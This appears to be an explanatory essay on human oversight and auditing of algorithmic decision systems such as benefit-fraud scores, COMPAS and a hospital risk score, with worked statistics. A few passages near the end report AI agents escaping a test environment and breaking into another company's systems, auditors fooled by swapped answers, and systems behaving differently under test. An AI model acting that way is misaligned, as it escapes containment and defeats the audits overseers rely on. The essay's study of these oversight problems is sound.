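# Human checks on algorithmic decision systems and whether people can lose agency over them

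## What a human check is and what losing agency would mean

A decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions about people, together with the rules and staff that turn its output into action. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, and welfare agencies use them to choose whom to investigate. Some systems contain artificial intelligence, while others apply a short list of fixed rules. The organisations that run them usually promise that humans will check the software. The check may be a clerk reading one file, a statistician comparing thousands of results or an engineer examining how the software works internally. Evidence that one of these checks works is weak evidence that the others do. Another worry is that people could keep all these checks and still lose the ability to steer the system.

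### One claim, from form to outcome

A hypothetical city office receives 20,000 benefit claims a year and uses software to look for possible fraud. One claimant cleans offices at irregular hours and rents a room in a shared flat. Her form and the city's existing records supply the input data: her income, household, months at the address and missed appointments. The software uses these to compute a score between 0 and 1, and hers is 0.83. The office has set its threshold at 0.80 because about 1,000 claims a year score that high, and its five investigators can handle about that many cases. Her claim therefore gets a flag. An investigator asks for bank statements, visits the flat and concludes that her flatmate is really her partner, so the city cuts her payment. Eight months later, an appeal board finds that the two are only flatmates.

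The board's finding is an outcome, meaning something that happens in the world after a decision. The score and the flag are outputs, which the office has on the day the software runs. Outcomes come months later, and most claims never have one. Nobody investigates the 19,000 claims below the threshold, so the number of wrong ones among them remains unknown.

The Dutch city of Rotterdam ran a real system much like this from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model, its code and its training data, found that the model used 315 inputs per person, including caseworkers' remarks on physical appearance. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by score, treated the top tenth as candidates for investigation and investigated about 1,000 people a year. Some had to hand over documents, and others had home visits from investigators, who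 reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to reduced benefits or large repayment demands.

### The kinds of check

Case review is a person's check of a single decision, before or after it takes effect. In the invented office, the investigator reviews a case before the city cuts a payment, and the appeal board reviews it afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions,
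treats real-time review as the most consequential kind in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), because a person can still stop an output before it does harm. Where there are too many cases, staff may review only a sample after the fact. The EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by then, and that errors in the cases outside the sample can stay hidden.

Rotterdam wrote in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the score only selected people for an interview and that a staff member always decided whether the benefit was lawful. The city argued that this limited the chance of bias. It does offer some protection, since a consultant who meets the claimant can clear her. But the consultant examines the claimant, not the decision to investigate her, and by the time she is cleared she has already been through the investigation.

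Input-output inspection means judging a system from the data it receives and the results it gives, without looking at its inner workings. Many authors call it black-box inspection. An analyst in the office or an outside auditor can do it, before launch on test files or later on a year's records. Suppose half of the 20,000 claimants are women, and the software flags 700 women and 300 men. The flag rates are 7 and 3 per cent, which violates a standard known as statistical parity:

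$$P(d=1 \mid G=1) = P(d=1 \mid G=0)$$

Here *d* = 1 means that a person is flagged, and *G* is the person's group. The gap might come from the gender field itself or from something correlated with it, such as part-time work. To find out, the analyst scores every file twice, once with the field set to "woman" and once with it set to "man", changing nothing else. If the scores stay the same, the gap comes from other inputs. Lighthouse Reports ran both tests for all 315 of Rotterdam's inputs, but only on the training data and on synthetic data made to resemble it. The training data did not represent the city's welfare population as a whole.

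Monitoring of outcomes compares the system's outputs with what later turned out to be true. Usually only the office can do this, because it holds the investigation results and appeal rulings, and it has to wait for them. Suppose investigators find something wrong in 150 of the 1,000 flagged claims. To interpret that number, the office also needs to investigate some randomly chosen claims. If it finds something wrong in 100 of every 1,000 of those, the score finds 50 per cent more problem claims than random selection, though 850 of the 1,000 investigations of flagged claims still find nothing. Rotterdam's own evaluation put its model at about that level, 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".

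The journalists also lacked data on outcomes, because the city withheld them on privacy grounds. They could test whether women scored higher than men, but not whether investigators found more violations among women.

In the remaining kind of check, a specialist with access examines the model and its design records to see which inputs the designers chose, which past cases they used, and who approved the threshold. The natural times to do this are before launch and after something has gone wrong. Access is hard to get. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam handed over its model, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. Records also need checking against the software. Rotterdam wrote in the Dutch Algorithm Register that its algorithm did not process age, but age was among the inputs of the model the journalists examined. The city rebuilt the model every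 year, so the entry may describe a different version, but someone reading only the entry could not tell whether it did.

An audit is a structured inspection against a stated standard by someone other than the system's makers, and it can use any of these methods. The 2023 version of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, for example, requires checks at several stages of a system's life. Before launch, the responsible department must set up tests of the data and the model for unintended bias. Outside experts must review any system above the lowest of four impact levels. After launch, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the directive was amended in June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and monitoring.

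A check can exist on paper or in code without anyone carrying it out. Rotterdam's programmers wrote a script to test whether the model flagged certain groups too often. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city never ran it, and the French social security agency CNAF never audited its own model for bias.

### Rules, trained models and rented language models

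How much an inspector can learn about the cleaner's score of 0.83 depends on the kind of software that produced it. The software might apply fixed written rules, such as adding 0.3 if the stated income differs from the tax record and 0.2 if the claimant has moved twice in a year. The inspector can then read the rules, recompute the score by hand and ask a lawyer about each rule. The rules stay the same until somebody edits them. They may still be bad rules, but anyone who reads them can see what they are and object.

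In a trained model, a program fits the rules to past cases instead of a person writing them. Rotterdam used people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud", and the "fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deceit. The result was 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person and each correcting for the errors of the trees before it. An inspector can read any single tree, but it is much harder to read up to 4,500 questions and foresee how the answers add up for one cleaner. A system is inscrutable when the people who must answer for it cannot understand it even though they have access to it, and this quite ordinary type of model already comes close. It is still easy to experiment on. The same file gets the same score every time, so the inspector can run thousands of altered files in an afternoon. But the model is rebuilt every year, and she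 then has a different one to test.

The third possibility is that the office rents a language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and responds to written instructions, and has it read each claim and rate the risk. Such models have billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and even experts struggle to interpret them. The office can see its own instruction and the model's answers, but usually not the training data. These models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same file may get a different rating on a second run, and testing each file once is not enough.

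The supplier can also change the model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, the AI director at the chipmaker AMD, after Anthropic updated its Claude model in February 2026. Laurenzo wrote that, with the same human effort, her team now needed 80 times as many requests and 64 times as much generated text, and got worse results. This is one team's account of programming work, but a benefits office that rents its model faces the same risk. Contracts can provide part of the remedy. The Government of Canada requires departments to obtain and keep every released version of proprietary software, and to retain the right to test it or have outsiders test it.

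### Agency over a system

Agency over a system is people's ability to set its purpose, find out what it does, and change or stop it. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" to AI seldom establish what control is, and their own framework can make this idea more exact. On their account, people in control can set goals that they have a plausible chance of reaching, and can then reach them reliably. The goal must not be something that is certain to happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not give anyone control over the sunrise. Reaching a goal takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, repeated because the surroundings keep changing.

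In the invented city, the council sets the goal, such as stopping wrong payments without harassing honest claimants, and can revise it. The checks do the sensing. Somebody then has to compare the findings with the goal and choose a response, and somebody has to carry it out by moving the threshold, retraining the model, reopening old cases or switching the software off.

The loop can break at any point. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures a room's temperature once a year, too rarely to control it. Periodic inspection, which repeats an audit at fixed intervals, may have the same weakness. Sensing also fails without the power to intervene. The EDPS notes that when Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A city can also lose control of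 its goal if its software cost so much that the council keeps a purpose it would otherwise drop.

Chin and colleagues add two further conditions. The means must have enough capacity to handle whatever situations arise, so an appeal board that copes with 20 appeals a month may fail when 1,000 arrive at once. The goals of the parts must also fit the goal of the whole, which they will not if investigators earn a bonus for every payment they cut.

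Chin and colleagues' framework leaves the meaning of "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. This is a weakness, because two people could agree on every fact about an office whose score beats a lottery by half and still disagree about whether the office is in control. The vagueness is probably unavoidable in a definition meant to cover both thermostats and governments, but no one can test a claim of lost agency without a stated goal and a stated standard.

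Agency therefore comes in degrees. Nobody has it completely, and people can lose it at one level and keep it at another. The invented office may be unable to explain why the cleaner scored 0.83 but still able to scrap the software and go back to drawing claims by lot. The EDPS uses "agency" more narrowly, to mean a reviewer's power to override the system in the case before her. Conversely, a reviewer may have that power in full and clear every claimant she meets, while nobody in her office can change the model that keeps sending them to her.

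Whether agency has been lost also depends on whose agency is meant. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a driver steals a truckload of parcels, so the driver has control and the delivery company does not. Rotterdam found bias in its model that it could not remove, suspended the model in 2021 and later gave up on building a better one. The city plainly kept the ability to stop, but the people on the list had no such ability, and human rights groups object that people singled out by such systems cannot even obtain a meaningful explanation. One party can also lose control without another gaining it. By a 2025 count that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a single fault could take control away from many organisations at once.

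Suppose an auditor reports in March that the invented office flags 7 per cent of women and 3 per cent of men. People who trust input-output inspection think such a finding, together with the outcomes, reveals most of what matters. Others want to know what inside the model produces the gap. Even if the finding is right in March, it may be wrong by January because of drift, a change over time in the system's behaviour or in the world it was built for. The investigators see the flagged claims one at a time, and they may not notice the pattern because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. If somebody does notice, it is unclear whether anyone at the office can act on it when the supplier owns the model.

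## The view that inputs, outputs and outcomes are enough

An auditor can find the gap between 7 and 3 per cent without looking inside the model. On one view she doesn't need to look inside, because inputs, outputs and outcomes show whether a decision system does its job and whom it harms, which is what a council or a court has to judge. Much of the theory behind this view comes from the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, whose paper *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) argues that no system is wholly beyond understanding, although he asks for more than measurement.

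### Inscrutability as a choice

Kroll calls it a category error to claim, as many technologists and critics do, that nobody can understand certain algorithms. He thinks they are looking at how the tool works when they should be asking why somebody built it, judged it good enough and used it on these people. Somebody always made that judgement. A bank that adopts a credit model has reasons for thinking it adequate for lending, and an outsider can demand those reasons and challenge them without following the model's calculations.

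He takes the terms "intensional" and "extensional" from logic. An intensional definition of a collection gives a rule, such as "the positive even numbers below ten", while an extensional definition lists the members: 2, 4, 6 and 8. Intensional understanding of a software system comes from knowing its goals, its requirements and how its designers tried to meet them. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and outcomes.

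Kroll wants to know who set the design requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected and why, and whether a harmful result would have occurred under any design or only the one they chose. Engineers of aircraft and medical devices start from properties that must always hold, and they write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the finished system works as intended. A benefits office could do something similar on a small scale. For example, it could specify that the software must never count an appointment against a claimant if the city cancelled it, and then test for that.

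Kroll thinks that information about the design process almost always exists, but that the people who need it for a review usually cannot get it. Designers also find it hard to foresee how a system will behave in the world. For both reasons, he considers measurement necessary. He does not say it is sufficient, so the view that reviews need no design records goes further than his.

He gives less weight to explanations of how the software reached a result. Wrong outputs come with explanations too, and a plausible one may make people trust the error more. Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes. "Your clothes raised your score" would be an accurate explanation, but the model would still be bad because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. A review of the model's validity should reject the model however strong the correlation is.

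His advertising example is less convincing. Companies spend heavily on advertising systems because they can measure clicks and profits, even though it is hard to say why someone saw a particular advertisement at a particular moment. But a badly chosen advertisement does almost no harm to the person who sees it, and nobody owes her an explanation. A claimant who has lost part of her income can reasonably ask for one, and good average results do not explain the decision in her case.

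When the people in charge of a system say they cannot understand it, Kroll blames their own choices. They may have fitted a model to whatever data they had without asking what it should capture, or failed to keep the records they would need to reproduce a result. He does not accept complexity as an excuse, because aviation systems are complex and still come with strong guarantees of safety. Sometimes the people in charge can understand a system adequately only by running experiments or collecting new data. He calls it malpractice if they deploy inadequate technology anyway.

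That is a strong accusation, and Kroll admits that hardly anyone has worked out what sufficiently responsible conduct would be. It is also not always clear who is at fault. An office that rents a language model had no say in how the supplier built it, but the office did choose to rent it.

Kroll recommends regular measurement, both for drift and for design choices that never matched the world, but he does not say how often. He argues that only checking the system against reality keeps the risk under control in either case. Organisations already do this for their own purposes, as a bank does when it tracks defaults. Which quantities they should measure, and how good the results have to be, is still unsettled.

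He also concedes that audits can never guarantee to uncover a system's mechanism. Two programs may give the same output for every file an auditor tries and different outputs for the next one. Even if each of the 315 inputs to Rotterdam's welfare model had been a yes or no, there would have been nearly 10<sup>95</sup> possible files. But he says audits can often show that a system is causing harm or behaving differently from what people expected, though people may or may not act on the findings.

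### How much an auditor needs to see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares four kinds of access a company could give an auditor: access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the trained numbers) and the trained model itself. The same data, procedure or skeleton can produce many different models, which may differ in accuracy and fairness, so only the trained model shows how the system in use behaves. The weakest access to the trained model is black-box access, which is enough for input-output inspection. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts, and they argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access.

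Their reasons are largely practical. The company does not have to reveal its code or data. The auditor can try out situations that have not yet arisen, and can reuse the same test if the developer switches to another type of model. Software is also easier to test than people are. To audit a human hiring panel, someone would have to bring its members together and give them a stack of applications, and they might not behave as they normally do. A program can score thousands of files, and fatigue or embarrassment won't affect the results. Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A company could run one version for the auditor and another for the public, and Cen and Alur themselves list manipulation among the problems still to be solved.

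They call black-box access a minimum and say it is not enough in every context. It cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen that weighting early on might have pressed the company to justify it or drop it.

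### An inspection, step by step

Consider another invented city, which also receives 20,000 benefit claims a year but has more investigators and flags 2,400 of them. Its claimants fall into two groups, A and B. After a year its records look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Flags | 1,500 | 900 |
| Confirmed frauds | 600 | 270 |
| Flags with no fraud confirmed | 900 | 630 |

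Before looking at any of these numbers, the auditor has to choose a standard. Suppose the city's rules allow the flag rates of the two groups to differ by at most five percentage points. In the notation of Cen and Alur, a system *f* complies when *g*(*f*) is zero or less, where

$$g(f) = \left|P(\text{flag} \mid A) - P(\text{flag} \mid B)\right| - 0.05$$

Choosing the standard afterwards would let the auditor, or the city, pick whichever one gave the answer they wanted. Checking many standards at once makes a false alarm more likely. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one even if nothing is wrong.

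She then needs the real decision records, which should include, for each claim, the inputs as they stood on the day, the score, the threshold, the software version and the claimant's group. The group is often missing. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Auditors must use historical data when there is enough, but they may not infer an applicant's race or sex, so the comparison leaves out applicants who did not state them.

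Comparing the groups takes only a minute once the records are available. The software flagged 10 per cent of group A and 18 per cent of group B. The gap is eight points, so *g*(*f*) is 0.03 and the system breaks the rule. With 20,000 claims, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The result could be different if the city handed over only 200 files from each group, with 20 flags in one set and 36 in the other. The gap would still be eight points, but with so few files, a true gap of five points or less could easily produce it. The verdict would then depend on what the auditor presumes, which is why Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. If the auditor presumes compliance, the city passes, because rejecting that presumption requires strong evidence. This gives the city an incentive to hand over as few files as it can. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the city must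 prove that it complies, and it fails on the same 400 files.

New York's rules require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not specify which presumption the auditor should start from. Cen and Alur point out that this could make the requirement impossible to meet, because a statistical test can reject its starting presumption but cannot confirm it. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool complies, and it does comply, no amount of data will make that finding significant.

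To find the cause of the eight-point gap, the auditor scores the files again with one input changed. Changing the group label has no effect, because the label is not an input. She then sets "months at the address" to 60 in every file. Suppose that 350 of group B's flags disappear, and 150 of group A's. The flag rates would now be 11 and 9 per cent, within the city's limit. She now knows that a recent move makes a flag more likely and that this accounts for most of the gap, but not whether people who moved recently commit more fraud. Perhaps earlier investigators looked harder at newcomers, and the model was trained on their files.

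Outcomes give part of the answer. Investigators confirmed fraud in 40 per cent of flagged claims in group A but only 30 per cent in group B, so a flag is weaker evidence against someone in group B. Among all claimants in each group, 6 per cent in group A and 12.6 per cent in group B were flagged but had no confirmed fraud. The auditor should not rely on these figures until the appeals are over, because investigators can be wrong, as one was about the cleaner with the flatmate.

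Nobody has investigated the 17,600 claims without a flag. Suppose the city investigates 500 of them at random from each group and finds ten frauds in each sample, or 2 per cent. This would suggest about 270 missed frauds in group A and 82 in group B, bringing the total fraud rates to 5.8 and 7.0 per cent. These estimates are rough, because each rests on ten cases, but they let the auditor compare the groups' fraud rates with their flag rates. Group B has about a fifth more fraud per claimant than group A, but 80 per cent more flags. Among people who did nothing wrong, the software flagged about 6.4 per cent in group A and 13.6 per cent in group B. The city would have to investigate 980 unflagged people who had committed no fraud to get these estimates, and it may find that hard to defend.

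So an honest claimant in group B runs about twice the risk of a pointless investigation. The city could act on that without understanding the model any better, for instance by removing the address field and measuring again, but it still wouldn't know why the gap arose. Fraud may be somewhat more common in group B. The past cases used to build the model may have been unbalanced, or investigators may search group B's papers more thoroughly, in which case even the confirmed frauds are not comparable between groups. Records of how the designers chose the training cases would help to tell these explanations apart.

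### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (May 2016) describes how the investigative newsroom examined the program using only scores, public records and outcomes. Through a records request, reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who had been scored before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. They matched these people to about 80,000 criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked a random sample of 400 matches and found that just under 4 per cent were wrong.

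The reporters had two years of follow-up data on 7,214 people and counted anyone arrested for a new offence in that time as a reoffender. They treated scores of 5 and above, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending. Of the defendants who were not arrested again, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received one of these higher scores. The opposite error was more common among white reoffenders, 48 per cent of whom had received a low score, compared with 28 per cent of black reoffenders. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, ProPublica found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

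Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, reanalysed the same data and rejected the conclusion. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects to the regression models and several definitions, but its main complaint is that the error rates ignore a difference in base rates, meaning how often each group reoffends. In ProPublica's own tables, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Northpointe preferred to measure how often a higher score proved correct, which was 63 per cent of the time for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants, close to equal.

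Both sets of numbers are correct, and a little algebra shows why they can coexist. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *h* the share of its reoffenders who got a higher score, and *v* the share of its higher scores that proved right. Of everyone in the group, a fraction *ph* are reoffenders with a higher score. For each of these there are (1 − *v*)/*v* people with a higher score who did not reoffend. Dividing by the share who did not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

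$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times h$$

The false positive rate for black defendants is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 45 per cent. For white defendants it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 23 per cent. If white defendants had had the same *v* and *h* as black defendants, their rate would have been only about 27 per cent, because their first factor is lower. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to produce most of the gap. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can be equally reliable for both groups and also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both.

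Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters, and cannot do so by further inspection. A judge who looks at a high score wants to know how often such scores are right, and the company has a good answer. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely she is to get a high score anyway, which the company's answer does not address. Some people conclude that unfairness is unavoidable whenever base rates differ. Others reply that fairness never required equal error rates, so there is no dilemma. Kroll accepts that the disparity follows from the arithmetic but still thinks the audit exposed a real problem that nobody had noticed. Black defendants more often had to post bail when they should not have, which made it harder for them to fight their cases.

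Both sides measure reoffending by new arrests, which is a weakness in their data. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, black defendants will be arrested more often than others who commit the same offences, and the score will look more accurate than it is. Neither side can detect this from its tables.

The company conceded no fault after the inspection and defended the score as it stood. The dispute had a wider effect on research, where it helped start a movement for algorithmic fairness and led mathematicians to work out which standards of fairness can be met at the same time.

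### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

American hospitals use commercial software to pick patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the extra-care programme. It asked doctors to consider the programme for other patients above the 55th percentile.

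The researchers tested for calibration, which means that people with the same score should turn out the same on average, whatever their group:

$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B]$$

Here *R* is the score, *W* and *B* are white and black patients, and *Y* is the outcome that the score is supposed to track. How well the software did depended on the choice of *Y*. It did well when *Y* was the cost of care in the following year. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But the software failed when *Y* was health. At the score that triggered automatic selection, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

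The software did not use race, so an auditor who checked only the list of inputs would have found nothing. Its makers had trained it to predict cost as a stand-in for need, but black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Software that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to rate black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the cost gap to barriers such as transport and work, and to relations between black patients and the health system, including mistrust and doctors' biases.

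To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection in which sicker black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier white patients above it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained three models of their own in the same way but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so comparing their overall accuracy would hardly have revealed these differences.

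The doctors' review made little difference to the share of black patients in the programme. That share was 19.2 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

This is stronger evidence for inspecting outcomes than the COMPAS case, because the finding did not depend on a contested definition of fairness. The programme existed to help people with complex health needs, and the software passed over many of them. But the researchers used more than inputs and outputs. They also knew that the software predicted cost, and they say that without such knowledge outsiders can only guess at the cause of a disparity. Broadly in line with Kroll's view, they could explain the bias from the outcomes and this one fact about the design, without tracing how the model combined its inputs.

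The analysis also showed what to repair. After finishing it, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the cost target with one that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. When the study was published, they were planning to include the improvement in a future version of the product.

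According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), two New York State officials wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software, on the day the study came out. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the researchers' objection was that the model was designed to predict cost.

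## The view that an inspector must also look inside

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the health score's bias only because they knew the software predicted cost. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that when a system needs close scrutiny, auditors should see its inner workings and the records of how its developers built it. The paper is mainly about large AI systems such as language models, so not all of its argument applies to a benefits score.

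### Levels of access

One step up from black-box access is grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the inside, such as the probability that a language model gave to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole model, including its parameters, also called weights, and the intermediate values it computes for each input. The auditor can also train the model further and see how it changes. Outside-the-box access is separate from these and covers what surrounds the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor of a benefits score built from decision trees, like Rotterdam's, would get roughly the following:

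| Access | What the auditor sees | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The score for any file she submits | Compare groups; change one input and score the file again |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate values, such as what each tree added to a score | See which trees pushed a score over the threshold |
| White-box | The whole model | Trace any score; search the trees for absurd rules; retrain the model and test it again |
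| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, design records, in-house tests | Find out what the "fraud" label covered and who chose the threshold |

White-box access speeds up the search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to find ordinary-looking inputs that make a neural network give an absurd answer. If she can see the model's internals, she can calculate which small change to the input would change the output most, make that change and repeat. Otherwise, she has to keep trying variations. Casper and colleagues note that many black-box search methods are just slower approximations of the white-box calculation.

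Looking inside can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might pander to its users' politics. An outsider can only try conversations and count how often the model panders, while an insider can also train a second program to guess from the model's intermediate values whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the second program fails, the information is probably not there for the model to use, though a weak program might miss it. A benefits office could run the same test for nationality.

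For a benefits score, the records may matter more than the weights. Rotterdam's "fraud" label also covered honest mistakes, which an inspector could not have discovered by running any number of test files or by reading all 500 trees.

Auditors rarely get this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, reports that outsiders often get only black-box access to leading AI systems, at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that nobody has a complete view, because a company's own teams have the deepest technical access but outside researchers and users often see behaviour that controlled tests do not bring out.

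Inspectors' access can be limited even after a serious incident. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

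Companies that object to inside access usually cite trade secrets and privacy. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have dealt with the same problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, and financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish leaks. An AI company could let auditors work on its premises, or let them run tests through an interface without giving them the weights. Designing such an interface is still an open problem, because some intermediate values would allow an outsider to reconstruct the weights.

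### O'Neil's reply

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms from outside, answered the paper in a February 2024 post on her blog mathbabe, *Black box auditing is fine*. Casper and colleagues had listed five limitations of black-box audits. O'Neil thinks that all five miss the purpose of an audit, which is to find out whether a system is harming people, and that explaining the harm is somebody else's job.

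One limitation is that auditors cannot try every possible input. They choose the ones they think relevant, and they have missed failures that only unusual inputs trigger. O'Neil answers that she avoids this choice by using all the historical data she can get, from the company or through a regulator, to see how the system treated real people. She thinks a general understanding of the system is unattainable, since even its programmers do not have one. She is right to rely on historical data for a benefits score that has been running for three years, because real claims are better evidence of how the city treats people than invented files are. But the limitation remains for a system that has not launched, which has no history, and for a chatbot, whose users can type anything.

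Casper and colleagues also warn that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass a simple test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs it measures. O'Neil replies that the reasoning does not matter as long as the system consistently passes, preferably on several tests. This answers the first worry well, because a bias that never changes anyone's result harms nobody, but she does not address the developer who adjusts outputs to pass the test.

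Goyal and colleagues tested how easily an auditor could catch such a developer. They trained 1,500 small models and simulated a company that sometimes reported a model's answer to a different input. Another program acted as the auditor and tried to distinguish swapped answers from honest ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 means guessing. With access only to yes-or-no predictions, the program stayed at about 0.5, however many queries it made and however much computing power it had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the neural network's last hidden layer another 0.06, and its first hidden layer another 0.05. Even with these gains, many swaps remain undetected.

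Some systems also behave differently when they are under test, and an auditor who sees only their answers may not notice.

An auditor who looks inside a model must still trust the company. Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) point out in *Fade to grey* that auditors work from outside out of necessity rather than preference. But with inside access, the auditor must tailor her method to each model and depend on whatever the company discloses. They would have her rely on as few disclosed facts as possible and back those facts with legal powers, such as access to data on the company's servers.

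O'Neil concedes that an outsider cannot test a system's parts separately, and that black-box findings give little guidance on how to repair a fault. She sees neither as a flaw, because an auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones she could fix. That conflict of interest is real, but an auditor could diagnose faults without selling repairs, just as air accident investigators establish why an aircraft crashed without selling parts for it. O'Neil's own example of a good audit finding is the treatment of black patients by the Optum software, the health score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. That finding led to a repair because Obermeyer and colleagues also knew what the software predicted. O'Neil is right about the least an audit must do, but her division of labour works only if someone else can examine the system's inner workings to find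 the cause, and an office that rents its model may have nobody who can.

The remaining limitation, according to Casper and colleagues, is that explanations inferred from outside a system are often unreliable, and they conclude that auditors need better tools. O'Neil agrees about the problem, calling explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", but concludes that auditors should stop asking for explanations and measure harm instead.

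### What 300 clean files show

A sample can miss most of the files that software could receive. Software with only twenty yes-or-no inputs can receive 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, different files. A city with 20,000 claims a year would see at most 2 per cent of those possible files in a year.

The auditor can still learn something about the files that actually arrive. Suppose she draws 300 of the 20,000 claims at random, has experts check each decision and finds no fault. If the true share of faulty decisions is *p*, the chance that all 300 look clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. By convention she rules out any value of *p* for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The largest value that she cannot rule out is

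$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx \frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

So even if an inspector finds no faults in 300 files, there could still be about 200 faulty decisions a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on the fault. Wrongly cutting 200 people's rent money is much more serious than sending 200 people a misspelt letter.

The auditor learns much less about small groups. A group that makes up 2 per cent of claimants has 400 claims, about six of which would be among the 300 files. Even if the software got one in ten of this group's claims wrong, all six files would look clean more than half the time. By the same calculation as before, six clean files cannot rule out a fault rate of 39 per cent, which would affect more than 150 people. The auditor can draw extra files from the group, but she would need about half of its 400 claims to lower the bound on its fault rate to 1 per cent. She also has to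 know which group to check, and twenty yes-or-no inputs define 760 groups by two traits alone, such as people who moved recently and have irregular incomes.

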